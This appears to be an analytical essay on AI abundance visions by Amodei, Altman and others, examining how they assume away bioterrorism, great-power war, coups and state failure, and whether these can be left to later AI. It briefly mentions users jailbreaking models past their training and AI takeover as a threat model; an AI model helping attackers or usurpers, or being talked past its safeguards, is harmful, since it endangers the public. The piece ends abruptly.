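# Misuse, War and Political Breakdown in Visions of AI Abundance

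## What the abundance essays promise and what the promises depend on

An abundance vision is a public essay or statement describing a much richer and healthier world that advanced artificial intelligence would make possible. The heads of AI companies have written the best-known examples, and technologists outside the companies have written others. The details vary, but in general AI systems surpass the best human experts, research speeds up many times over, and within a decade or so most diseases have cures and poor countries are growing at unprecedented rates. The writers mostly assume that no major war, biological attack, coup or collapse of government interrupts the work.

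Two essays state the promises of AI abundance most clearly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a detailed forecast for medicine, poverty and politics. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a shorter and looser piece about the 2030s.

Amodei's forecast starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. His predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after such a system exists. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wrote that it could be one to two years away.

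The medical promise depends on AI speeding up major discoveries in biology. Amodei estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same few people often make them, and often later than they could have. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. He infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and that AI could supply enough talent to raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some discoveries depend on others.

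At this pace, he argues, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. People might live to about 150.

He is less confident about benefits outside the laboratory. He thinks 5 to 10 years is a reasonable time for "maybe 50%" of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. For the developing world's economies, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. That would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within 5 to 10 years. He says that none of this will happen by default.

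Altman gives fewer numbers but makes a broader claim, that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In his account, AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots and data centers, and the cost of intelligence falls toward the cost of the electricity that runs it. With abundant intelligence and energy, and with "good governance", which he adds in parentheses, people could in theory have anything else. He proposes that developers first solve alignment and then make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

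Outside the companies, Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who posted their vision on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a loop in which wealth buys energy, energy runs more AIs, and the AIs produce ideas that create more wealth. They also hope that AI negotiators could settle disputes between countries by simulating a war and agreeing to the deal its outcome would have forced. They note that this works only if both sides can stick to the deal and enforce it.

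### From a discovery to a dose

Malaria shows how much must happen before a discovery benefits people. Amodei uses the example himself, saying that the disease has been hard to eradicate because people need treatment each time they catch it, and that a one-dose vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. Suppose powerful AI designs such a vaccine.

The research needs data centers with chips and steady power, and laboratories that can buy reagents and animals. Chips are the easiest of these to cut off. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, so he expects that a political decision can slow a country's AI.

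The next step is trials, for which Amodei allows about a year per drug, reasoning that a treatment with a large effect needs less testing than one that barely works. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. A malaria trial has to run where people catch malaria. Clinics there must stay open throughout the trial, staff must be able to find the volunteers again, and other countries must trust the regulator that reviews the results. If fighting scatters the volunteers halfway through, the trial has to start again.

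Manufacturing depends on open trade and on contracts. A vaccine plant typically buys ingredients, filters and vials from several countries. A firm that builds one for a disease that mainly affects poor people relies on someone's promise to buy the doses. That promise is worth little if no court will enforce it or the government that made it has fallen.

Somebody then has to pay for the vaccine, and most of the patients cannot, because income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, against $75,000 in the United States, by Amodei's figures. Their governments may not be able to either. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (1989) observed that a poor country may be unable to fund even basic health care from "a slender national tax base", and concluded that the obligation must cross borders. So the vaccine depends on foreign donors who still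 have money to spare, and on officials who pass that money on. Amodei counts corruption among the main obstacles, because corruption and poverty make each other worse.

Delivery is the last and least technical step. Nurses and drivers must get their wages, vaccines must stay cold in transit, and parents must trust the clinic enough to bring a child. Amodei worries about people who refuse the new treatments, but he expects the problem to shrink because most people have eventually accepted most health technologies.

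These steps run in series, so the vaccine doesn't arrive if any one of them fails. Trade, power, wages and trust have to hold along the vaccine's route until it is delivered, but the whole world doesn't have to be peaceful and well governed. Health workers wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, in the middle of the Cold War. Better technology can also shorten the route. Amodei suggests eliminating the mosquitoes with gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population. One or a few releases would then replace the treatment of millions of people. A government would still have to authorize the release, and its neighbors would have to tolerate it, because mosquitoes cross borders.

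### Four kinds of breakdown

Four kinds of event could break the route in many places at once:

- **Biological attack.** A person, group or state deliberately releases a disease agent to kill or disable people on a large scale. Amodei's forecast covers "natural" infectious disease, so a pathogen that someone has engineered falls outside it.
- **Great-power war.** States with the largest militaries and economies, such as the United States and China, fight each other directly. Embargoes and proxy wars can damage the same supply lines, but they fall short of this.
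- **Seizure of power.** A few people, a company or a state take control of a country, or of many countries, by unlawful means. Tanks around a parliament are the familiar form. An elected leader who uses the office to escape removal is another.
- **Government failure.** A state cannot or will not do what its people rely on it to do. Outright collapse counts, and so does the more ordinary case of a health ministry that exists mainly on paper. The usual term for the missing ability is state capacity: being able to carry out decisions, for example to tax, vaccinate and enforce contracts. Will can be missing too. O'Neill, in *Justice Across Boundaries*, notes that even states committed to universal rights often lack both the competence and the will to secure them.

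Any of these can bring on another, as when a lost war topples a government.

Solving alignment would not remove the risks of misuse, war and political breakdown. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, so an aligned system could still serve an attacker, a general or a usurper. Amodei made this point in 2026 by asking readers to imagine an AI that simply follows instructions, "a country of mercenaries", and to consider what terrorists or a dictator might do with it. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) similarly argues that the fundamental danger is the sheer power that superintelligence confers, together with lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, and that neither requires an AI to escape human control. He adds that much alignment research, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

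An AI aligned to refuse harmful requests would stop some attackers, which is valuable. Amodei used "aligned" in roughly this sense in 2024, when he wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. But refusals are only as reliable as the developer makes them. Amodei concedes that users can "jailbreak" any model, or trick it past its training, and that not every company runs the extra filters that catch what slips through. An army that trains its own model also decides what the model refuses.

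Altman's idea of alignment is more ambitious. He wants systems that act toward what "we collectively really want" over the long term, and such systems would presumably refuse to help a usurper. But someone has to establish what people collectively want. Elections and courts do some of this where politics works, while the usurper does it after a coup.

### Leaving a fact out and assuming something false

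No forecast can mention everything, so an essay about medicine may reasonably leave out war. The omission matters if the forecast depends, without saying so, on war not happening. O'Neill's *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987) offers a way to tell, developed for ethical theories rather than forecasts. Critics had long complained that these theories were too abstract, and O'Neill thought most of the critics were objecting to the wrong thing.

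O'Neill uses "abstraction" to mean leaving a fact out and reasoning in a way that does not depend on it, as all language, physics and accountancy do. Idealization means assuming something false of the things under discussion and relying on that assumption in the reasoning. O'Neill writes of the predicates assumed in idealization: "Where those predicates are unsatisfied the reasoning simply does not apply."

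Suppose every country has features *x*, *y* and *z*. An argument that uses only *x* and *y* abstracts from *z*, and its conclusion applies to every country, whatever form *z* takes. An argument that also uses *w*, which no country has, applies to none of them, however careful the reasoning. If some countries have *w*, the argument applies to those and implicitly excludes the rest.

Her main example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. In *Constructivisms in Ethics*, an address she first gave in 1988, O'Neill (2015) argues that Rawls not only abstracts, by taking knowledge away from the choosers, but also makes them independent of one another in a way that is "false of all human beings". She calls this "idealisation masquerading as abstraction". The theory leaves out people who do not fit the ideal,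 although it seems to apply to everyone. In the 1989 paper, O'Neill makes the same criticism of theories that treat states as fully sovereign and independent, which no state is.

We can therefore test a conclusion in an abundance essay by adding back a fact the essay left out and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The claim that AI would quickly design a malaria vaccine still holds if a country with malaria has a corrupt health ministry, because the design work does not depend on the ministry. With respect to that fact, the claim is an abstraction. The same claim fails if a war cuts off chips and power, so the result depends on both the claim and the fact added back. The claim that half of the health benefits will reach the poorest countries is more fragile, because unpaid nurses alone are enough to make it fail.

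Philosophers have disputed whether the distinction between abstracting and idealizing holds up. Holly Lawford-Smith objects that leaving a feature out amounts to asserting that it is absent, which would make every abstraction false too. On that view, an author who does not mention war has denied that there will be one. Simon Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, answers that O'Neill's account of bracketing rules this reading out, because an argument that omits a feature is meant to hold with or without it. He also rejects Henry Shue's suggestion that idealizing adds something good while abstracting removes something bad. Hope asks whether a world without slavery has freedom added or domination removed, and finds no answer. A world without war raises the same puzzle, so the test has to be what the conclusion depends on, not how the author phrased the omission.

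In *Abstraction and Idealization*, the political theorist Greta Favara raises the objection that matters most for the essays. She accepts the logical difference between abstraction and idealization but denies that it settles much, because a false assumption may work for one purpose and fail badly for another. O'Neill herself allowed that assuming frictionless motion is useful in physics. Favara wants readers to ask what a theory is for and then whether its assumptions suit that purpose.

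This seems right, so the judgment on Amodei is mixed. He offers his essay partly as an inspiring goal, a picture of the world "if everything goes right", and assuming peace does little harm to a goal. But he also gives percentages and a span of years. Anyone who uses those figures to set a health budget or a rule for AI companies is treating them as a forecast, and the figures must then be lowered if the assumption of peace is false.

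## How the essays set misuse, war and political failure aside

Hardly anyone who writes an abundance vision denies that a war or an attack could spoil it. The writers mention the danger, or some of it, but keep it from affecting the forecast. They do this in five ways. Some let a reader add the danger back and correct the figures, while others make that difficult.

### Five ways of leaving a danger out

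The broadest way to set these dangers aside is to make the whole essay conditional. Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by offering to sketch what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right". This excludes every danger, including those he has not thought of. The condition is honest, but it gives the reader no idea how likely it is to be met. Similarly, a patient who is told she will walk in six weeks if everything goes right needs to know how often that happens for the prediction to be useful.

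The essay's closing passage narrows the condition, calling the better world plausible "if everything goes right with AI" (reproduced in Richard D. North's critical notes, 2025). A border war unrelated to AI would break the opening condition but not this one, even though it could shut ports and laboratories.

North complains that it is a tautology to say the world will be better if everything goes right, and that everything has never gone right with any earlier technology. He has a point about the general claim that the world will be "better". But Amodei also makes specific claims, such as the 95% fall in cancer, which are not tautologies because they could be false even if everything went right. They are still hard to refute, because if the cures don't arrive on time, Amodei can always point to something that went wrong.

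A writer can also cover the risks in a separate document. Amodei wrote in 2024 that if an AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks", a subject he mostly kept for other occasions. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, he had warned for years about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control and lost jobs. He explained that he usually talked about risks and seldom about benefits because market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while people could still change the risks, and because a company that praises its own product sounds like a propagandist. The drawback of separate documents is that a reader may see only one, and neither weighs the cancer figure against the risk of an engineered plague.

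Altman states his condition in a three-word parenthesis, "(and good governance)", and applies it only to his claim that people could have "anything else". He predicts abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s without any condition. But data centers and power stations also need a government that keeps order, so bad governance would reduce the supply of intelligence and energy as well as what people could do with them. Amodei also puts his condition in parentheses when he calls AI's basic development and many of its benefits inevitable "(unless the risks derail everything)", but they are not inevitable if the risks could derail them.

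Altman's plan has two steps, alignment and then wide distribution of superintelligence, and neither deals with a state that wants a war or a person who wants a weapon. Wide distribution does address one kind of political breakdown, the seizure of power, since a usurper gains less from a tool that everyone has, but it also gives attackers access to that tool. Altman does say that the safety issues need solving "technically and societally", and that users should have freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on. Those bounds could include rules about weapons, but he does not say who would enforce them.

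Altman relies on recovery instead. He writes that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", so although "some things will go really wrong", people will learn. Trial and error works well when people survive the errors and have time to correct them. It worked in aviation, where a crash killed hundreds of people at most and investigators could then change the design. A nuclear exchange would leave much less room for a second attempt. Altman ends his essay by wishing that we may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence, which is close to the condition Amodei sets at the start of his.

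The boldest claim is that AI itself reduces the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI would "improve warfare, when it has to happen", because commanders and political leaders with AI advisers would make better decisions and so cause fewer deaths. Even if he is right about the deaths, a war that killed few people could still cut off supplies of chips and fuel.

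The general principle appears in a line from Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of rival visions of AI, quotes the line and concludes that Andreessen presents technology as the only viable path forward. If everything good follows from growth, then peace and honest government do too, and growth cannot depend on them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls this sort of optimism "Panglossian", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks he lives in the best of all possible worlds, though its example is Andreessen's view of wages, not of war.

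Amodei makes a weaker claim of this kind about dictatorship. One passage of his essay, which a reader named Lockwood excerpted and published with his own notes, discusses Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei imagines an AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket" that no dictator could block. He says only that it "could create a wind at the backs of dissidents". North sees no obvious way for it to do even that, because control of information in a country starts with the airwaves and the handsets, and authoritarians are good at controlling both.

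When an essay states a condition, readers can at least ask what happens if it fails, but nothing prompts them to ask when the essay leaves the step out. If AI does reduce the danger, the forecast may be too low, so readers have to study wars and dictatorships before they know whether to raise or lower it.

### Peace comes fourth

Amodei says much more about politics than Altman does. *Machines of Loving Grace* has a section on peace and governance, and it is gloomier than the essay's reputation suggests. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favor democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favor health. AI can help any side in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance may even give autocrats an edge. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability "perhaps not even likely", and says that people who want AI to favor democracy will "have to fight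 for that outcome". *One Person, One Bot* (2025), a proposal for a more democratic use of AI, quotes that last line and calls it true and inspiring, but warns readers not to take it at face value because it also serves a campaign on behalf of the companies that own the technology. The warning is reasonable, but Amodei's admission that the good outcome is "perhaps not even likely" suggests that the essay is not purely a sales pitch.

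Amodei does not assume that peace will come about on its own, but the placement of his section on it is a problem. He covers five topics in order: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. The fourth section begins, "Suppose everything in the first three sections goes well". He says that peace might not follow even then, but he does not ask whether the first three can go well if peace and governance go badly.

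In many places the essays could not set misuse, war and political failure aside. A malaria vaccine, for example, needs chips, trial sites, open ports and foreign donors, and a great-power war in the third year could take away all of them.

The timing makes this worse, because the political contest comes at the beginning, while the health benefits arrive over 5 to 10 years. Amodei thinks democracies need the upper hand "when powerful AI is created", and wants a coalition of them to get it partly by keeping chips from their rivals. Those rivals would then have a strong motive for sabotage or war in the first years, before most of the new drugs had finished their trials. The coalition would also share AI's benefits with countries that support it, so a poor country's access to medicine might depend on which side its government took. Amodei does not account for this when he estimates that half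 of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries.

The order may simply reflect what Amodei knows best, since he has professional experience in biology and neuroscience but calls himself an informed amateur in development economics. North thinks the first two-thirds of the essay give a straightforward account of what AI can do for research, but that the rest looks like "wishful speculation".

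The essay is sensibly arranged from the most certain topic to the least certain, but its more certain forecasts depend on the less certain ones. A benefit cannot be more probable than a condition it requires. Taken literally, "perhaps not even likely" puts the chance of such a condition at about one half or lower, so no benefit that requires it can have a higher probability than that.

That would be too harsh, though. Amodei doubts that liberal democracy will triumph and politics will be stable, but medicine can advance under less favorable conditions. The Soviet Union was not a liberal democracy, yet it proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated much of the vaccine. The health forecast depends on clinics staying open and great powers not fighting each other, and Amodei gives no probability for that more modest condition.

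We also can't justify the order by assuming that health and wealth produce peace. Amodei himself says development and democracy are loosely linked, with frequent backsliding. North adds that many countries got richer under quite or very authoritarian governments, including two or three of the East Asian economies that Amodei cites as a precedent for fast growth.

The order also affects how people read the essay. In his notes on the health section, Lockwood calls it alarming that Amodei does not acknowledge how many people existing medicine has never reached. He then corrects himself, because Amodei does discuss the problem later, though less clearly. North has a similar worry: he would love to see the medical advances arrive in 5 to 10 years, but expects the politics of paying for them to take much longer.

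Amodei hopes that if the democracies turn their lead in AI into a durable advantage, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union fell, when Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had won for good looked most plausible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on the authority that AI companies claim for themselves, objects that "eternal" rules out the political contest that the rest of Amodei's section treats as real and unfinished. This reads a lot into one adjective, since Amodei presents the idea as an optimistic case and says it would be hard to achieve. But the victory of 1991 did not last. Russia annexed Crimea 23 years later, and only a continued lead in AI would make a second victory permanent.

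The other criticism concerns the essay's title, which comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post, observes that the poem's image of people "watched over by machines of loving grace" now suggests an AI that rules as a benevolent dictator. The post connects this image with Amodei's very tentative suggestion that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources. In such an economy, whoever controlled the AI systems would control everyone's income, so a coup would gain its leaders more and harm its victims more. The hopes in the essay's section on work and meaning therefore depend on those in its section on peace and governance being fulfilled.

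### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the first essay, written to jar people and provoke a public debate. Amodei asks his readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027 and that they, the readers, must advise a major state on how to respond. He would worry about five things. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use its citizens to cause destruction. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. It might disrupt the world economy simply by taking part in it. The pace of change might destabilize society in unforeseen ways.

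Destruction and the seizure of power are both misuse, but Amodei expects different people to be behind them. Someone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so Amodei worries most about actors who are already strong. Where attack is much easier than defense, even a weak attacker can cause destruction, and there are far more weak attackers than strong ones. Across millions of people and a few years, he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons, with casualties potentially in the millions, though he does not expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible. In 2024 he forecast that natural infectious disease would be nearly eliminated over a similar span.

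His emphasis has moved far since 2024, when he imagined an AI in everyone's pocket that coached dissidents. In 2026 he worries that a genius in everyone's pocket could make "everyone a PhD virologist". He also worries about personal AI agents that get to know their users over years and shape all of their opinions on a government's behalf.

The promises, however, have barely changed, and if anything one has grown. In a chapter that begins, "If we put aside security risks or assume they have been solved", Amodei recalls suggesting that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. The last chapter begins by supposing that people have dealt with all the earlier risks, and in it he expects a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". In 2024 the compressed century was a prediction about biology and medicine, but it now covers science and the economy in general.

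The growth figures are harder to compare. The 2024 figure of 20% a year was a dream scenario for developing countries, while the 2026 figure of 10–20% is for growth in general. If the 2026 range also applies to poor countries, an income of $2,000 a head would grow in ten years to about $12,400 at 20% but only about $5,200 at 10%, ignoring population growth. At 10%, sub-Saharan Africa would fall far short of the Chinese income level that Amodei hoped it could reach. He gives no reason for the wider range, and he cannot have widened it to allow for attacks or coups, because he has just assumed they won't happen.

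He qualifies the dates in a footnote, saying that many effects of powerful AI, good and bad, may come a few years after the technology itself. Elsewhere in the essay he attributes such delays to companies that are slow to adopt AI, not to war or terrorism. His own remedies could also cause some delay. He wants to deny China chips so that democracies have time to build powerful AI more carefully, and he describes this as a slight moderation in the pace of development. Slower development should mean later cures, but he does not account for this delay when he dates the benefits.

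The structure of the second essay partly explains this. Amodei takes the risks one at a time and begins most chapters by supposing that the world has dealt with the earlier ones. The chapter on terrorism assumes that AI systems do what people want, and the chapter on the economy assumes that nobody has used them for terror or conquest. This keeps each problem manageable, but near the end he admits a "genuine tension between the different dangers". A government that overreacts to bioterrorism could build a surveillance state. Democracies need weapons against autocracies, but a leader who wants to stay in power could turn those weapons on the country's own citizens. Mass unemployment could leave an angry public to face all the other problems. A reader who assumes that the world has solved bioterrorism also has to ask how, because some solutions would make tyranny more likely.

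Two of the four kinds of breakdown still have no chapter. Great-power war appears mainly as conquest, in which one country's AI overwhelms everyone else's. A long and destructive war between rivals of similar strength is discussed in little more than a footnote, where Amodei says that differing views of whether nuclear deterrence still works might destabilize it. In 2024 he took seriously the problem of governments too weak to deliver a vaccine, but it is not among the five risks.

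*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei's treatment of war. It calls his picture of democracies at odds with autocracies "Manichean" and says he leaves out the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and its rivals feel less safe and arm too. "Manichean" goes too far, because Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, just behind the Chinese Communist Party, and puts AI companies fourth. The complaint about the security dilemma is stronger. Amodei writes that the only way to respond to autocratic threats is at some level to "match and outclass them militarily", but he says little about what the autocracies would do in the meantime.

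The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a friendlier critic, raised a similar objection in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He found much of Amodei's essay good and entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before, but objected to its adversarial framing and its commitment to racing.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas that includes a part on a resilient society. In its announcement the company says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence, and that it wants to help "build resilient institutions". The company now treats resilience as something people still have to build, a real change from 2025, when Altman wrote that society *is* resilient.

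OpenAI's policy paper has not changed Altman's forecast of abundance in the 2030s. In the announcement, OpenAI puts no figures or dates on the benefits, which a policy paper need not do, and calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It asked for comments, received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000. But if institutions are not yet resilient enough, abundance could arrive before they are, and Altman's readers would want to know what would happen to it in that case.

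### Whether it is fair to hold peace fixed

The obvious defense of these essays is that every forecast holds something fixed. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for the US Congress, assumes that current laws will generally stay the same, so that lawmakers have a baseline for measuring a new bill. Nobody takes this as a prediction that Congress will pass nothing for ten years. Amodei could likewise say that his essay shows what powerful AI could do for health in a world at peace, and that other people can work out how much a war would reduce those benefits.

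Amodei could add that people need a goal. He writes that fear is one kind of motivator "but it's not enough", and that people need something to fight for. Such goals seem to be scarce. *One Person, One Bot*, though suspicious of his motives, finds it "astounding how few positive scenarios are out there". A vision that lists what might go wrong in every paragraph is unlikely to rally people. Amodei also warns that everything he says could easily be wrong, and invites experts in biology, economics and international relations to write a better version.

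North thinks that "splashing hope everywhere" does little to help people consider how unpredictable the technology is, and he doubts that effort by brave and dedicated people can guarantee the outcome Amodei hopes for. This is an argument against relying on the vision, and Amodei would accept much of it, since he says he does not know whether his better world is realistic.

There is a stronger objection to the comparison with budget forecasts. It is reasonable to hold something fixed if the change under study doesn't affect it, but powerful AI would affect peace. On Amodei's own account, the systems that speed up medicine also help terrorists, strengthen autocrats and give the great powers something to fight over. In 2024 he wrote that the pace he predicted was "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence", so assuming peace at that pace ignores a risk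 that the pace itself increases.

The essays treat AI's effect on war and politics as zero. An optimist could argue that the effect will be good, since Andreessen believes AI might make peace more secure and Amodei hopes it might help dissidents. If so, the forecasts are too low, which is still a reason to estimate the effect.

People do not need this assumption to have a goal either. They can work toward a world without malaria while knowing that the vaccine depends on open ports, paid nurses and a decade without a great-power war. They would also know what they had to protect. Amodei comes close to this in his section on peace, where he asks for sacrifice and commitment and promises nothing. That section is among the more stirring parts of the essay, and he could have put it first.

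## Whether these problems can be left to governments or to later AI

Someone who leaves war or terrorism out of a forecast may expect governments to deal with it, since security is their job, or expect AI to do so once it is capable enough. If either expectation is right, the omissions in the abundance essays do little harm.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought set out the case for leaving the problems to AI and then reject much of it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and so improves very quickly. Like Amodei, they think this could fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

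### The argument for waiting

If superintelligence is coming, work done today on anything except alignment is wasted. A misaligned superintelligence will take control regardless of anyone's plans for preventing coups or plagues, while people can use an aligned one to prevent them far better than they could by themselves.

The case for leaving these problems to later AI is more persuasive than it may sound, because later systems might do the same work far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by under 5% a year, while the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. If that continues, later systems may produce in a few days as much as today's arms-control experts could write in their careers.

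Waiting might also make people richer before they have to face the worst dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that as incomes rise, societies spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and are more likely to become democracies. They add that this helps only if the wealth comes before the catastrophic risks.

The argument holds only if nothing irreversible happens before aligned superintelligence exists and whoever controls it wants the problems solved. It also treats alignment as unconnected to everything else, which seems wrong. A developer whose country is close to war will be under pressure to skip safety tests, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such races to favor whoever takes the most shortcuts. Work that prevents a war may therefore also improve the odds of alignment.

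### Dangers that come before the remedy

AI can make a danger worse before it is able to manage that danger. The clearest case is a seizure of power, because a group could take over a country or an AI company using systems of only intermediate ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because helping people who already hold some power is easier for AI than seizing power alone. After a successful coup, its opponents could not use a later superintelligence to restore the constitution, because the coup's leaders would control the superintelligence.

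A biological attack raises a similar timing problem. The attacker needs AI that can help with one pathogen, while the defenders need protective equipment in warehouses and working laboratories in many cities. If superintelligence arrived a year after the pathogen was released, it might design a vaccine to protect the survivors, but it would be too late for the people who had already died.

War could come early because governments expect superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a state that thinks its rival will soon have an effective missile defense, and so feels pressure to strike while its own missiles can still get through. A promise that American AI will solve the world's problems in three years, which gives Americans a reason to be patient, might also give the Chinese government a reason to act before then.

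The point about timing is weaker for government failure. Many countries already have health ministries that barely function, and people die waiting for better ones. But a ministry can usually be rebuilt later, whereas a coup might leave no way to fix the problem.

People could try to delay the dangers instead of speeding up the remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until people have had time to think about who should own what is out there, with AI's help. Developers could similarly wait until defenses are ready before releasing models that would help someone make a pathogen. But this works only while every developer capable of building such a model cooperates.

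### Chances to act that close early

Some solutions are available only now. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons, and early norms can last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has barely changed in nearly 60 years. A rule made today about whether machines may fire without a human decision would affect coups as well as wars, since a usurper with obedient robots no longer has to persuade soldiers.

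A deal is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to offer one afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth the same on average as a 20% chance of getting all of them, but most governments would much prefer the guarantee, because the gamble carries an 80% chance of getting nothing.

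The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost every American might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain enormous power from AI, those people will work harder to block any restriction.

It isn't clear how anyone would make the winner keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the deal is possible "in principle at least". They hope that AI will eventually help states make commitments they cannot break, but this may come too late for the deal. Amodei's entente strategy, his plan for democracies to gain a lead in AI, would leave even less time to bargain, because a state that is sure of winning has less to gain from insuring against defeat.

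Biological attacks fit this pattern less well. Hardly any government expects to gain from a plague, so most will still want an agreement later. But if a company publishes a model that can help an attacker, nobody can recall all the copies.

### Treaties and training take years

The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. If technology had moved ten times as fast while diplomacy had kept its actual pace, those 25 years of weapons development would have taken two and a half years, and the treaty would still have been more than two decades away.

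MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 happening at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The problem would be the same if the century kept its normal length but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

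Small procedures cause delays too. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of quick approval, yet the American regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the delay may have been because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

AI could draft a treaty in seconds and might help check that both sides obey it. But legislatures would still have to ratify it, and generals would have to believe the inspections worked. Politicians also serve for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office before it was an election issue. Strengthening a weak government is slow too, because the country has to train nurses and auditors and pay them reliably for long enough that they stay.

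### Whoever controls the AI decides what it is for

An aligned AI solves the problems its users give it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that superintelligent help might reach only the heads of AI companies, or some group within one country, or nearly everyone. Leaders may also ignore its advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but they choose their advisers largely for loyalty and shared views.

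Later AI may not solve these problems, because the people in power may not ask it to. A usurper will ask how to stay in power, and a corrupt minister is unlikely to ask how to detect corruption. A general may ask how to win a war when he could have asked how to avoid it. This affects biological defense least, because almost every ruler wants protection from a plague, although some will want their own supporters protected first.

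MacAskill and Moorhouse think developers can help address this by deciding how AI should respond to such requests. A model could refuse to help with a power grab, even a legal one, or give a politician only advice that serves the public. Developers have to make those decisions before the crisis, and the decisions protect people only if the usurper cannot train or buy a different model.

### What can reasonably wait

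MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of drug discovery can wait, because if AI will soon speed it up enormously, searching for drug candidates by hand today will make a real difference only until that AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences until later, because both will probably come late in the explosion.

In the malaria example, this means the design of the vaccine can wait, but work on the clinics that will test it on volunteers should start now. A charity that believed Amodei's dates should probably spend less on searching for new compounds and more on cold storage and nurses. This would be risky, because patients would lose out if the AI came ten years late.

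Each breakdown involves both research that later AI could do and action that governments have to take. Researchers can leave the invention of better pathogen detectors to later AI, and perhaps better methods for verifying treaties or auditing a ministry's accounts. Governments still have to buy the detectors that already exist, sign the treaties and hire the auditors. Waiting makes sense for problems of knowledge when the delay does limited damage and the people in control will want the answer. But the four breakdowns are mostly problems that require somebody to agree to something or build something.

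### Who is handling them now

Later AI may come too late to solve most of these problems, so governments need to deal with them. Several tried to in November 2026.

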